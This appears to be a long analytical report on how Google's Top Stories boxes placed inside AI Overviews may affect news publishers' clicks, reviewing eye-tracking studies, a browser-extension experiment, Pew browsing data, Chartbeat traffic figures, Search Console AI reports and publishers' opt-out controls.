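The claim of over 80% deserves the most caution. Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* based it on a live Semrush chart, Deda's figure of 82.5%, and seoClarity's estimate of just over 62%. Deda's figure covers only searches for brand names in the United States (the rate in Germany was 40.4%), and seoClarity's is well below 80%. AI Overviews had clearly become common by October, but these sources don't establish a rate of 80% for Google searches in general, and they provide very little evidence about searches for news.

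### Counts since July

NewzDash does not appear to have published a second count of embedded boxes, and its competitors do not appear to have published any. News Dashboard, a rival firm, separately reviewed the Google visibility of UK and US publishers in 2025 by news category, including how often AI Overviews appeared, but Google did not introduce the embedded box until the following year. A similar review of 2026 could provide the first independent check on NewzDash's count, if the firm separates boxes inside AI Overviews from those elsewhere on the page.

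The only newer sign of a trend is an anonymous remark in Digiday's *Media Briefing* in December 2026. The head of search optimization at a news publisher said the team had been seeing more Top Stories carousels in AI Overviews, but gave no number and may have been describing only one publisher's searches.

The embedded share is probably higher now than in July, because AI Overviews have spread to many more searches, giving Google more pages where it could embed a box. The size of the rise is impossible to estimate, because Ahrefs measured the September increase in its general keyword data and in brand names, and Google could have left its treatment of news unchanged.

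### Whose articles appear

Very little evidence exists about which outlets benefit. The BBC and the Guardian were prominent in both of Tobitt's test searches, and Caring Times, a care-sector trade magazine, was also prominent in one. The first US screenshot included the New York Times and Yahoo.

Most of these outlets are among the largest news sites in their countries. Caring Times is the exception, which suggests that a specialist outlet can appear in the box when a story falls within its subject. But three results pages can't show how often that happens, or whether any of these outlets did better than they would have in a separate box.

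The separate Top Stories box has favored large outlets in the past. In *Search as News Curator* (2019), Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos audited the box on US news searches and found that a small number of outlets accounted for most of the articles shown. Google may have changed its systems since then, so the finding may not describe the box today. If Google still favors large outlets and uses the same system to fill the embedded box, moving the box into the AI answer will give those outlets a better position without opening many places to others.

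Links in the text of AI Overviews follow a different pattern. Xu and colleagues compared the sites each AI Overview cited with the other results on the same page. On average, 31.5% of the cited sites were among the top five results, 48% were among the top ten, and 70.2% were among all the first-page results. The other 29.8% did not appear in those results. A high ranking is therefore neither required for a link in the AI Overview nor a guarantee of one.

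Cited sources absent from the first page averaged 0.757, slightly above the 0.724 for those that were present, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites' credibility. The absent sources also included a much smaller share of social media and other user-posted material.

Google's citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated on a few sites than the links in its ordinary first-page results. The five most-cited sites received 20% of all citations in AI Overviews, whereas the top five sites in the first-page results received 47% of the links. More than half of the sites cited in AI Overviews appeared only once in the 40 days. Much of the difference in concentration may reflect fewer links to a few huge platforms, since social media and similar platforms received half of the first-page links but 14% of the citations. The figures don't show that Google divided its links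 more evenly among news outlets.

USA Today, with 2.8% of citations, was the only news publisher among the five most-cited sites. The other four were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram.

These figures don't cover the embedded box, because the researchers finished collecting data two months before anyone reported seeing it. Google may also choose the box's articles by different rules than it uses for the links in the text. If so, the introductory sentence could take its facts from one outlet while the row of articles below it shows only that outlet's competitors.

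Shehata advises publishers to check whether the mix of outlets differs between Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews and separate ones, but NewzDash has not yet published such a comparison. A tracking firm could find out by recording both sets of links on the same pages and comparing the embedded boxes with separate boxes for similar searches.

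## Experiments and browsing records on clicks

No published study appears to compare clicks on embedded boxes with clicks on separate ones, and Shehata had no such comparison to report in July. The argument that embedding increases clicks therefore depends on three claims: people look mostly at the top of a results page, links near the top get more clicks, and the AI-written text doesn't satisfy people before they reach the articles. Researchers have tested all three, but never on a page with an embedded box. The evidence is good on where people look and weaker on how much position matters for news. Evidence from general searches goes against the claim about the AI-written text.

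### Where people look

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory in November and December 2025. Each person completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. The pages imitated Google's, with an AI Overview above ten ordinary results.

On average, participants looked at the AI Overview for 27 seconds per page and at all ten results combined for 15 seconds. The AI Overview also got more attention per word, at 170 milliseconds compared with 100 for the first result and 70 for the second, so its length doesn't explain the difference. Participants spent about four times as long on the part of the page they could see without scrolling as on everything below it.

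Participants spent 59% of their viewing time on the AI Overview and 9% on the first result. In an older experiment, on pages with no answer at the top, the first result received 31%. Allawati and colleagues suggest that an AI Overview in effect pushes the first result down to where the fourth or fifth used to be, though they caution that the two experiments used different pages and different people. If the same happens to a separate Top Stories box under a long AI Overview, the box loses most of the attention it would get at the top of the page.

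A place at the top doesn't guarantee attention, however. Allawati and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked most at the first result even when ads appeared above it. They suspect that people read AI Overviews partly because the text interests them. An embedded box would presumably also need interesting headlines and pictures to get attention.

The experiment's pages had no links inside the AI Overview because links complicated the eye tracking. The researchers also left out political and medical topics, and about three-quarters of participants were under 29. The results show that people read AI-written text at the top of a page, but they don't show whether people would go on to look at a row of news articles beneath the text's first sentence.

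The row's position within the AI Overview probably matters a lot. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* used screen recordings of 70 people in the United States, who each carried out eight searches, six of which produced an AI Overview. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reported a median scroll depth of 30% of the AI Overview. A row of articles after one sentence would be within that range, but many people would never reach one at the end of a long answer.

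Surveys give a rough idea of how many people read the AI-written text at all. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* gives the split by age, from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those 65 and older. The question was whether people ever read the summaries, so 60% is not the share of AI Overviews that get read.

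Most people who use the summaries say they also look further down the page. In a survey by the polling firm Morning Consult (2025), 10% of US adults said they always relied on the AI summary alone. Another 18% said they usually used the summary but sometimes scrolled further, and 31% said they used the summary and the ordinary results equally often.

### Does a higher position bring more clicks?

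News articles at the top of a list clearly get more clicks than those at the bottom. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment on how people choose political news, in which top-ranked articles received 17.8% of clicks and bottom-ranked ones 7.8%. In the researchers' statistical model, moving the same article from the bottom to the top raised its estimated chance of being clicked from between 3.5% and 7.7% to between 9.2% and 18.9%, which is about two and a half times as high.

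But that experiment concerns the order of articles within a list, and Google is moving the whole list. A model of this kind divides people's choices among the articles on offer, so it can't be used to predict whether the whole row will get more clicks in a new place on the page. The model does give publishers good reason to want the first place in the row, especially on a phone, where people may have to swipe to see the rest.

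The researchers found that the number of likes shown with an article alone predicted people's choices better than either its rank or its political stance did. Articles showing the most likes received 21% of clicks, and those showing the fewest received 7.2%. Top Stories boxes don't show likes, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that what appears beside a headline can matter as much as the headline's position. An article keeps its picture and outlet name in both kinds of box.

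*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) examined people's browsing records and found that Google's ranking had a weaker effect on their choice of news articles than on their choice of other pages. The top results were, if anything, slightly more likely to be news, so the difference doesn't seem to come from Google ranking news lower. Perhaps people compare headlines when looking for news but take the first link when looking for a bank's website. If so, estimates based on all kinds of searches will exaggerate how much a news publisher gains by moving up.

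### Does the AI-written text satisfy people first?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that hid AI Overviews from some participants. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States. Each installed a browser extension and kept it for up to two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It removed every AI Overview for 374 people and moved the rest of the page up to fill the gap, left Google's pages unchanged for 396, and sent 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, which means few could have adjusted their behavior because they knew what the researchers were testing.

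The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, from the April draft of the paper.

| Kind of search | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| AI Overview lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No AI Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

AI Overviews cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. In a June revision, which the trade publication PPC Land described, the reduction was 39.8%, from 0.62 clicks per search to 0.37. The share of searches that ended without a visit to any outside site rose from 54% to 73%. When Google had no AI Overview to show, the extension changed nothing and the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if AI Overviews caused the difference.

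Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including the AI Overviews, so links inside the Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks. People did not make up for them by searching more, either. Those who stayed for the full two weeks made about 98 searches each with normal pages, and hiding the AI Overviews did not meaningfully change that number. People with normal pages made 16 visits each to outside sites from the same kinds of search, and hiding the AI Overviews added about 7.6 visits per person.

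Google has argued that the clicks people still make from pages with AI Overviews are higher quality. According to PPC Land, the revised paper tested this by measuring how long people stayed on the website, how often they used the back button, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups. People whose AI Overviews were hidden also rated Google Search just as highly.

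The registered plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500 participants, but the final number was smaller. This matters little for the main result, which is large and precise, but more for subgroups such as searches made to reach a particular website, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These results probably overstate how many clicks are lost when a Top Stories box is embedded in an AI Overview. The experiment tested AI Overviews as they were in January and February, months before anyone reported an embedded box. A single sentence above a row of articles answers fewer questions than a full AI Overview, so it should take away fewer clicks. Nobody appears to have tested how the length of the AI-written text affects clicks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

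### Position on the page in the same experiment

Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews at the top of the page nearly halved clicks, while those lower down had no effect. These results do not necessarily mean that publishers lose nothing when something else comes first, as in the news-first layout.

But Google chose where each AI Overview went, and it seems to have put them lower on the page for searches where people were likely to click anyway. With the AI Overview hidden, people clicked 0.69 times per search when it would have been lower on the page, compared with 0.60 when it would have been at the top. Agarwal and Sen make the same point and say that isolating the effect of position would require an experiment that varies it. More than 80% of AI Overviews were at the top, so the figures for lower ones rest on much less data.

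The results by rank are more useful for judging the summary-first layout, in which the Top Stories box is below the AI Overview. When an AI Overview was at the top, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the AI Overview. The second result got 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. Each lost roughly half its clicks or slightly more, so being the first result under the AI Overview did little to prevent the loss.

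If a separate Top Stories box behaves like an ordinary result, it would also lose about half its clicks when placed under a full AI Overview. An embedded box could get many more clicks than that. A publisher could also lose about half its clicks from the box when Google adds an AI Overview to a page where the box used to come first, unless the embedded box recovers most of them.

The carousel now also appears in AI Mode, where people may click less. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search across all their searches, compared with 0.52 for people with normal pages. Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory because many in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found ways around it.

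### What browsing records can and cannot show

Before this experiment, the best-known evidence was a study by Chapekis and colleagues, first published in July 2025 in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. In browsing records from March 2025, people clicked in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% for other pages.

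The Pew study followed 900 US adults, chosen to be as representative as possible, through 68,879 different searches. Its sample has an advantage over Agarwal and Sen's, which consisted of paid online participants who had to use Chrome on a desktop as their main browser. But the Pew researchers only observed people's behavior, so differences in clicks may partly reflect the type of search. AI Overviews tend to appear on questions and longer searches, and people who ask a factual question may be less likely to click a result whether or not they see an AI Overview.

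Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that compared searches of similar length and wording and allowed for some people clicking more than others, but the gap hardly changed. They estimated that, for a three-word search with no question word or verb, the odds of a click with an AI Overview were about 54% of the odds without one. However, two people can type searches with the same length and grammar when one wants a quick fact and the other wants something to read.

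Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests how much this matters. Among people who saw normal pages, searches with an AI Overview averaged 0.38 clicks and other searches averaged 0.63. This gap of 0.25 is what a browsing study would measure. Among people whose AI Overviews were hidden, searches that would have shown one averaged 0.61 clicks and other searches averaged 0.66, a gap of only 0.05. The kind of search therefore accounts for about a fifth of the original gap, and the AI Overviews for most of the rest. Pew's gap may well have a similar explanation, although its participants were different and Google changed its pages in the ten months between the studies.

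Google disputed Pew's findings when they came out, objecting to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. Pew didn't record the results pages people saw, which is a real weakness. It collected copies on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, and used them to decide which searches had an AI Overview. The results page for a news search could have changed completely by then. If such errors were random, they would have made searches with and without an AI Overview look more alike, so the true gap could have been larger than the one Pew reported.

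The two studies also measured clicks differently, so only the size of the reduction is comparable. Pew recorded what a person did next after each visit to a results page, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click from a search, which is probably one reason Pew's click rates are so much lower. Clicks on search results were 47% lower with an AI Overview in Pew's data, and all outside clicks fell by 38% to 40% in the experiment.

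Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used a third method and found an effect in the same direction. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* compared visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the corresponding articles in other languages as Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. They concluded that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's traffic. This method avoids comparing different kinds of search, but something else that affected only English articles at the same time could have distorted the result.

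### From citation links to a row of headlines

Links inside AI Overviews have so far brought in very few visitors. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, though they counted only the first three sources. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Agarwal and Sen reported that citations received about 8% of all clicks in their experiment.

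The figures were higher in the screen recordings, where 19% of phone users and 7.4% of desktop users clicked a citation, according to Search Engine Land. That is eight of 42 people on phones and two of 27 on desktops. Each person saw several AI Overviews, so the rate per search would have been lower. The difference between devices is worth following up because Google released the embedded box on phones first, but ten people who clicked are far too few to establish it.

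These figures are a poor guide to how often people will click on a Top Stories box. A citation is usually a small link for checking a statement the reader has just read, so there is little reason to open it. Each headline in a Top Stories box leads to something the AI-written text has not covered, so the box should get considerably more clicks than citations do.

In the June version of the experiment, hiding AI Overviews added 25 clicks per 100 searches. If citations produced 8% of the 37 clicks that remained when AI Overviews were shown, they brought in about three. On pages like these, a Top Stories box inside the AI Overview would have to add about eight times as many clicks as the citations did to bring the total back to what it was without an AI Overview. It could much more easily get more clicks than a separate box further down the page, because that box has already lost clicks to the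 AI Overview above it.

How AI Overviews affect a site may also depend on where it ranked before. Other researchers found that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer a possible reason why their own result for Wikipedia differed. Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of the ordinary results, but AI Overviews link to it often. Wikipedia already ranked prominently, so it had more to lose. By the same reasoning, what news outlets gain from a Top Stories box inside an AI Overview would depend on where the separate box had appeared on the page.

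Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent as one way to preserve publishers' traffic. An embedded box comes close to that proposal, but they have not tested whether it works.

### News searches remain untested

None of the research on AI Overviews isolates searches for news. Agarwal and Sen divided searches by purpose, and 71% were for information, a category that would include breaking news, recipes and homework questions. PPC Land reported that hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks per search in this category. Chapekis and colleagues sorted searches by wording, not subject. The two studies of how people choose news articles didn't test the effect of AI-written text.

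The experiment's mix of searches was also unlike news searches. AI Overviews appeared on about 41% of them, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches a few weeks later. People following a developing story might be more willing than others to open an article after reading a sentence of context, as Google assumes. Or they might have seen the news elsewhere and want only the latest fact. The 38% to 40% reduction could therefore be too high or too low for news.

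A version of Agarwal and Sen's extension could settle much of this. On news searches with an embedded box, it could leave the page unchanged for one random group, move the box below the AI Overview for a second, and remove the AI-written text but keep the box at the top for a third. Comparing the first two groups would show how many clicks the box gains from being inside the AI Overview rather than below it, and comparing the first with the third would show how many it loses because of the AI-written text. The extension works only in Chrome on desktop computers, however, so Google would probably have to run any test on phones.

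## Publishers' traffic figures and Google's click data

News sites were already losing Google traffic quickly when Google finished releasing the embedded box on US phones. The most quoted figure, a 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026, comes from Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement software to publishers and counts pageviews on its clients' sites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, Chartbeat's 2026 Publisher Playbook put the fall at 40.2% for Google Search, compared with 21.9% the year before, and at 34.3% for Discover, compared with 6.6%.

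### What fell by 40%

Search Engine Journal pointed out that Chartbeat doesn't specify whether these percentages describe the number of pageviews from Google or Google's share of all pageviews. ECO's *Google Search cai 40% num ano como fonte de tráfego dos publishers* (2026) and AFP's report in The Straits Times both treated them as traffic.

The annual falls of 21.9% and 40.2% for Google Search are probably falls in pageviews rather than in share of pageviews. They compound to a two-year fall of 53%, but Chartbeat's figures show that Search's share fell by nearly 46% over the same period, from about 9% to 5%. A 53% fall in pageviews would fit that figure if the network's total pageviews also shrank by about 14%. The same calculation for Discover, whose share fell by 28.4%, also gives a total about 14% smaller. The two results would be unlikely to agree if the annual figures measured something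 else.

Google Search probably sent these sites about 60 pageviews in July 2026 for every 100 it sent in July 2025. Chartbeat doesn't say how many sites it counted or confirm that they were the same ones in both years.

Much of this fall happened before the embedded box existed. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat data cited in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported a 34% fall in the year to December.

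Chartbeat's quarterly reports also show the sharpest recent drop in 2025. In North America, search engines together supplied 21% of pageviews in the third quarter of 2025 and 16% in the fourth, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. Their share was 13% in the second quarter of 2026 and 12% in the third, when Google released the box. These figures date the decline only roughly, because a share can also fall when other sources grow.

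The biggest US outlets lost much less. Press Gazette's *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (2026) found that visits from unpaid search results to the ten largest news brands fell by 16% in the year to July 2026. Their visits from all sources fell almost as much, by 15%. Press Gazette chose the ten by their size in July 2026, which leaves out any site that had lost enough traffic to drop off the list. It also counted visits instead of pageviews. Still, 40% is probably an overestimate of the normal loss for a large US news site.

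### Why the 40% can't be used to judge the embedded box

Google completed the US phone release on 17 July, so the box was fully live on US phones for only 15 of the month's 31 days. Chartbeat's network is also international. Its earlier report, *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape*, drew on more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, and in July NewzDash found embedded boxes in only two countries.

Even a large effect would hardly show in such a total, and the published figure alone can't establish whether the box raised or cut clicks. Suppose, generously, that a tenth of the network's Google Search pageviews came from searches that got an embedded box after 17 July. If the box raised clicks on those searches by half, it added about 2.4% to the month's pageviews, and the fall without it would have been 41.6% instead of 40.2%. If it cut those clicks by half, the fall without it would have been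 38.7%.

Clicks on ordinary results had begun to recover on pages with AI Overviews before the box appeared. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the click-through rate measured by the marketing agency Seer Interactive rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February. Google also changed its spam filtering in June and again in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Spam Update, Image Search Data In GSC* (2026). Any of these changes could have affected a publisher's traffic between June and September, so the box may not be the reason it gained or lost readers.

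### DMG Media's 89%

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, gave the CMA more alarming figures in its *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*. The search-data firm Authoritas took the measurements in June and July 2025. On UK desktops, the click-through rate was 25.23% when the Mail ranked in the top ten and the page had no AI Overview, and 2.79% when the page had an AI Overview with a visible Mail link. This 89% fall was the largest of the four DMG reported. The others were 87% on UK phones, 85% on US desktops and 87% on US phones.

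These rates come from different searches, so the AI Overviews may not have caused the whole gap. The 25.23% is also high for an average. DMG's submission cites rates from 2.4% to 27.6% for Google's top ten links, depending on position, so the Mail's average was close to the rate for the best position. One likely reason is that many of its regular readers reach the site by typing "Daily Mail" into Google, as DMG explains elsewhere in the document. People who do that nearly always click. If such searches were more common among the pages without AI Overviews, they would exaggerate the loss.

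A wider Authoritas study of UK publishers put the loss per search at almost 50%, according to *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025). That is much closer to the 38% to 40% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

The 89% loss applied to searches that showed AI Overviews, not to all of the Mail's search traffic. AI Overviews appeared on nearly 14% of the UK searches DMG tracked in July 2025. If every search had brought the same number of clicks, losing 89% on those pages would have cut the total by about 12%. DMG's parent company still blamed AI Overviews for a 15% fall in digital advertising revenue in the year to September 2025, according to Tobitt (2026), in *DMGT reports revenue dip as Google changes hit traffic for Mail publisher*.

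All of this happened about a year before the embedded box appeared. DMG's most relevant complaint was that AI Overviews "regularly" appeared above the Top Stories box on entertainment news. NewzDash later found that entertainment had the highest rate of embedded boxes in both countries, so the Mail's celebrity coverage may now be getting a better position than the one DMG complained about. DMG's figures are too old to show whether that brought any readers back.

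### USA Today's World Cup

The men's football World Cup produced weeks of predictable searches for scores and match reports, but almost all of the matches came too early to test the finished version of the boxes. The tournament ended on 19 July, two days after Google finished the US phone release. USA Today's publisher tried to beat AI Overviews to World Cup news, and Digiday and Search Engine Land both covered the effort in June, before anyone had reported a Top Stories box inside an AI Overview.

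USA Today had 89.9 million visits in July 2026, according to Press Gazette, down from a peak of 203.5 million in November 2024. Both figures count visits from every source, and the peak came in the month of a US presidential election. Neither figure measures how the World Cup articles did in search.

### What Search Console now counts

Until December, publishers couldn't separate clicks on AI features from their other Google clicks. Google launched an AI report in Search Console for some sites on 3 June and extended it to the rest on 31 August, but the report showed only impressions, as International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported. On 1 December, two days before a deadline set by the CMA, Google added clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide.

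Publishers can divide the figures by page, country, device and date. Google counts two links to the same site in one AI answer as a single impression in the chart, according to MediaNews' *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce*. Google is also introducing "query groups", which collect similar searches under a topic. For each group with more than 100 impressions, a publisher can see what share of AI answers linked to its site, in bands of 20 percentage points.

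Google leaves individual searches out of the report because, it says, many are unique and could compromise people's privacy. The report also omits positions, so publishers can't use it to identify clicks from an embedded box. Google hasn't confirmed that it counts the box's links in this report, but it probably does, since they are inside the AI Overview.

Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday that publishers have to export the data by hand and that an export stops at 1,000 rows. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day has 6,000 new pages a month, so an export listing pages would leave out most of them. Daily totals for one country and one type of device need far fewer rows.

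Dicker also objected that publishers have no baseline because there are no figures from before the rollout. This is true of AI Overviews but not of the embedded box. The data go back to May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*, before the first reported sighting of the box at the end of June.

A rise in AI clicks after the launch could be clicks that the separate Top Stories box used to get. If Google moves boxes that supply 300 of a newspaper's daily clicks into AI Overviews, and people click as before, the AI report will show 300 extra clicks a day but the newspaper will have gained no readers. The newspaper can detect a gain only from its total clicks from Google.

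### Google's claims about the clicks

Google presented the new data with two encouraging statistics. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reported the first, that nearly a third of clicks in AI features take people to a site they haven't visited in the past year. International Business Times Australia described these as sites the person had not visited *from Search* in that time. By that definition, someone who opens the Guardian's app every morning could count as a new visitor to the Guardian. Google published no method and no equivalent figure for ordinary results, so the statistic doesn't show whether AI features are better than ordinary results at introducing publishers to new readers.

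The second statistic is that, among sites with daily impressions in AI features, 50% get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. This figure counts every site equally, regardless of size. For example, a small site might get 10 clicks from 200 AI impressions, a rate of 5%, against 4% from Search overall, while a large site gets 2,000 clicks from 100,000 AI impressions, a rate of 2%, against 8% overall. Half of these sites do better in AI features, but the one that does worse has nearly all of the AI impressions.

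The search consultant Nati Elimelech found a similar pattern across ten sites, including large news publishers. Search Engine Journal reported that their combined click-through rate over the 30 days to 28 November was 2.7% from AI features and 7.1% from web search. The gap was widest at sites with high overall click-through rates. Well-known news sites would often be among these, because people who search for a site by name usually click on it. The comparison therefore depends partly on how many readers use Google to find a site they already know.

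Click-through rates are easy to distort. A logging error reduced the impressions recorded on 9–11 November, which raises the apparent click-through rate for those days. Software that checks AI answers for marketing firms lowers the rate, because it creates impressions but never clicks. In an extreme case, one Search Engine Journal article got 10.35 million AI impressions in 18 days and a click-through rate of 0.07%. Almost all of its impressions in the ordinary report came from a single search, repeated word for word. An average that includes an article like that is useless for judging the rest of the site.

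### Publishers' first readings

Barry Adams, the search consultant who had called Top Stories traffic "safe-ish" in 2025, told Digiday he expected the data to show some clicks from AI, "but not that many". An executive at an entertainment publisher was "pleasantly surprised" by click-through rates above 1%, according to Digiday. Dicker described a site whose overall click-through rate had halved in a year while its clicks held up reasonably well, because impressions had grown much faster. A lower click-through rate in these reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a site has lost readers.

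Only one of the publishers Digiday quoted mentioned the embedded box. The head of search who had noticed more of these boxes said "There's got to be clicks in there," but was guessing and hoped that later data would confirm it.

Lily Ray, the consultant who first spotted the box, offers a better hint. She looked at the new report for more than 30 sites and listed fresh celebrity and television news among the pages with the highest click-through rates from AI features. In a post reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, she suggested that Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews might be the reason. Her guess fits NewzDash's high rate for entertainment. But she singled out articles on where to buy an outfit, which readers have to open to find the shop, wherever the link appears. She had no data on link positions, so she couldn't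 separate the effect of the box from that of the subject matter.

### A test around 17 July

Publishers could test the box's effect by comparing how their Google clicks changed on phones and on desktop computers, which would be better evidence than anything they have reported so far. Google's confirmation of 17 July covered phones and did not mention desktop computers. Other causes, such as a big story, a change in spam filtering or a general loss of interest in news, should affect clicks on both, though not always equally.

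Phone and desktop clicks can also change by different amounts for unrelated reasons, such as readers being away from the office on summer holidays. NewzDash found no embedded boxes outside the US and UK up to 28 July, so Canadian data could help account for this by showing how phone clicks changed without the box. The table uses invented figures for a publisher's average daily clicks from Google Search.

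| Readers | Before the box | After the box | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phones | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| US desktops | 40,000 | 33,600 | −16% |
| Canadian phones | 10,000 | 9,200 | −8% |
| Canadian desktops | 4,000 | 3,520 | −12% |

If clicks from US phones had fallen by the same percentage as clicks from US desktops, there would have been 84,000. There were 90,000, about 7% more. In Canada, where there was no box, phones still did about 4.5% better than desktops, which leaves about 2.5% attributable to the US change. If the affected searches would have brought a tenth of the publisher's US phone clicks without the box, clicks from those searches rose by about 25%. In this example the box helped, even though total clicks from US phones fell by a tenth.

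The "before" period should end by 28 June, since some people were seeing the box by the next day. The "after" period should start on 17 July and is safest if it ends on 28 July, the last day on which NewzDash's check supports using Canada. The test should exclude sports articles because of the World Cup. Twelve days of news is very little for one publisher, since a single scoop can double its traffic, so the test would need dozens of publishers to pool their figures.

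The test would require daily clicks from Google Search for each article, country and device. The ordinary Search Console report is the right source because its totals include AI clicks, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* noted. Publishers can also identify visits from Google in their own server logs, which don't have the report's 1,000-row limit. Chartbeat may be best placed to run the test, since it already collects pageviews from thousands of sites and publishes figures by region and device.

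This comparison would measure the combined effect of everything Google changed on US phones but not on desktops in those weeks, including any AI Overviews it added to breaking news. To isolate the effect of the box's position, the publishers would also need a tracking firm's record of the layout each search produced on each device. They could then select searches where both devices showed an AI Overview, with the box inside it on phones and below it on desktops. NewzDash may already have that record if it kept its results by device.

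A site can also measure clicks from Google's AI features by switching the features off altogether. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that tried this and estimated that they supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. For a news publisher, this test would compare being in AI Overviews with being absent from them, but it would not show where the Top Stories box works best.

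Search Console offers at most 16 months of history, so publishers that want to run the July comparison should export their May 2026 figures before September 2027.

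## What opting out of AI features does to a place in the box

A publisher that opts out of Google's AI features almost certainly loses its place in the embedded box, although Google has not confirmed this. It can still appear in the separate box, but only on searches where Google shows one, and Google has little reason to rearrange a results page because one outlet has left. UK rules forbid Google from punishing publishers for opting out, but most of that protection applies only outside the AI features and so doesn't cover the embedded box.

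### Four controls

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for ordinary search and for its AI features, so a publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews risks disappearing from Search. Google offers four other controls, which publishers often confuse with one another.

Many publishers start with Google-Extended, a line in a site's robots.txt file. Shehata explains that it covers the training of future Gemini models and "grounding" (giving a model web pages to draw on as it writes) in the Gemini app and some of Google's cloud services. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the AI exclusion setting, Google-Extended also limits training of the models that write AI Overviews. But it doesn't stop those models from using a site's articles to answer searches, so a newspaper that blocks Google-Extended can still have its reporting summarized in an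 AI Overview. It also stays eligible for both kinds of Top Stories box.

If a site uses the AI exclusion setting in Search Console, Google won't show its links or content in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features in Discover, and won't use its content to write answers there. The setting isn't a ranking signal in the rest of Search. Google may still use the site's pages for general purposes, such as understanding the language people search in.

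The other two controls are instructions that a publisher adds to its pages. "Nosnippet" stops Google from showing a text preview of a page and from using its content as direct input for AI answers. "Noindex" removes the page from Google Search.

| Control | Embedded box | Separate box | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AI exclusion setting | Almost certainly lost | Still eligible | No effect |
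| Nosnippet | Unclear | Probably still eligible | Listed without a text preview |
| Noindex, or blocking Googlebot | Lost | Lost | Lost, or at serious risk |

Whether nosnippet removes an article from the embedded box depends on how Google fills the box. Google links to a page in an AI Overview only if it can show a snippet from that page. If the same rule applies to the box, nosnippet removes the article. If the Top Stories system picks the articles, which seems more likely, the article might stay, because the box shows a headline, a picture and an outlet name, not a snippet. A publisher could then withhold its text from the AI-written summary and still have its headline appear below it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

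Using "nosnippet" to keep a headline in the box would also remove the article's text preview from ordinary results. Shehata warns that Discover heavily suppresses articles without previews, though he gives no figures. He recommends a narrower version, "data-nosnippet", which covers only marked passages. A newspaper could use it to withhold most of an investigation from AI answers while leaving the opening paragraph available for previews.

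### From a UK test to every website

Google began working on the exclusion setting under pressure from the CMA. The regulator proposed its publisher conduct requirement on 28 January 2026, and Google then announced that it was developing a specific opt-out from its AI search features. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google said it was still "exploring" the idea.

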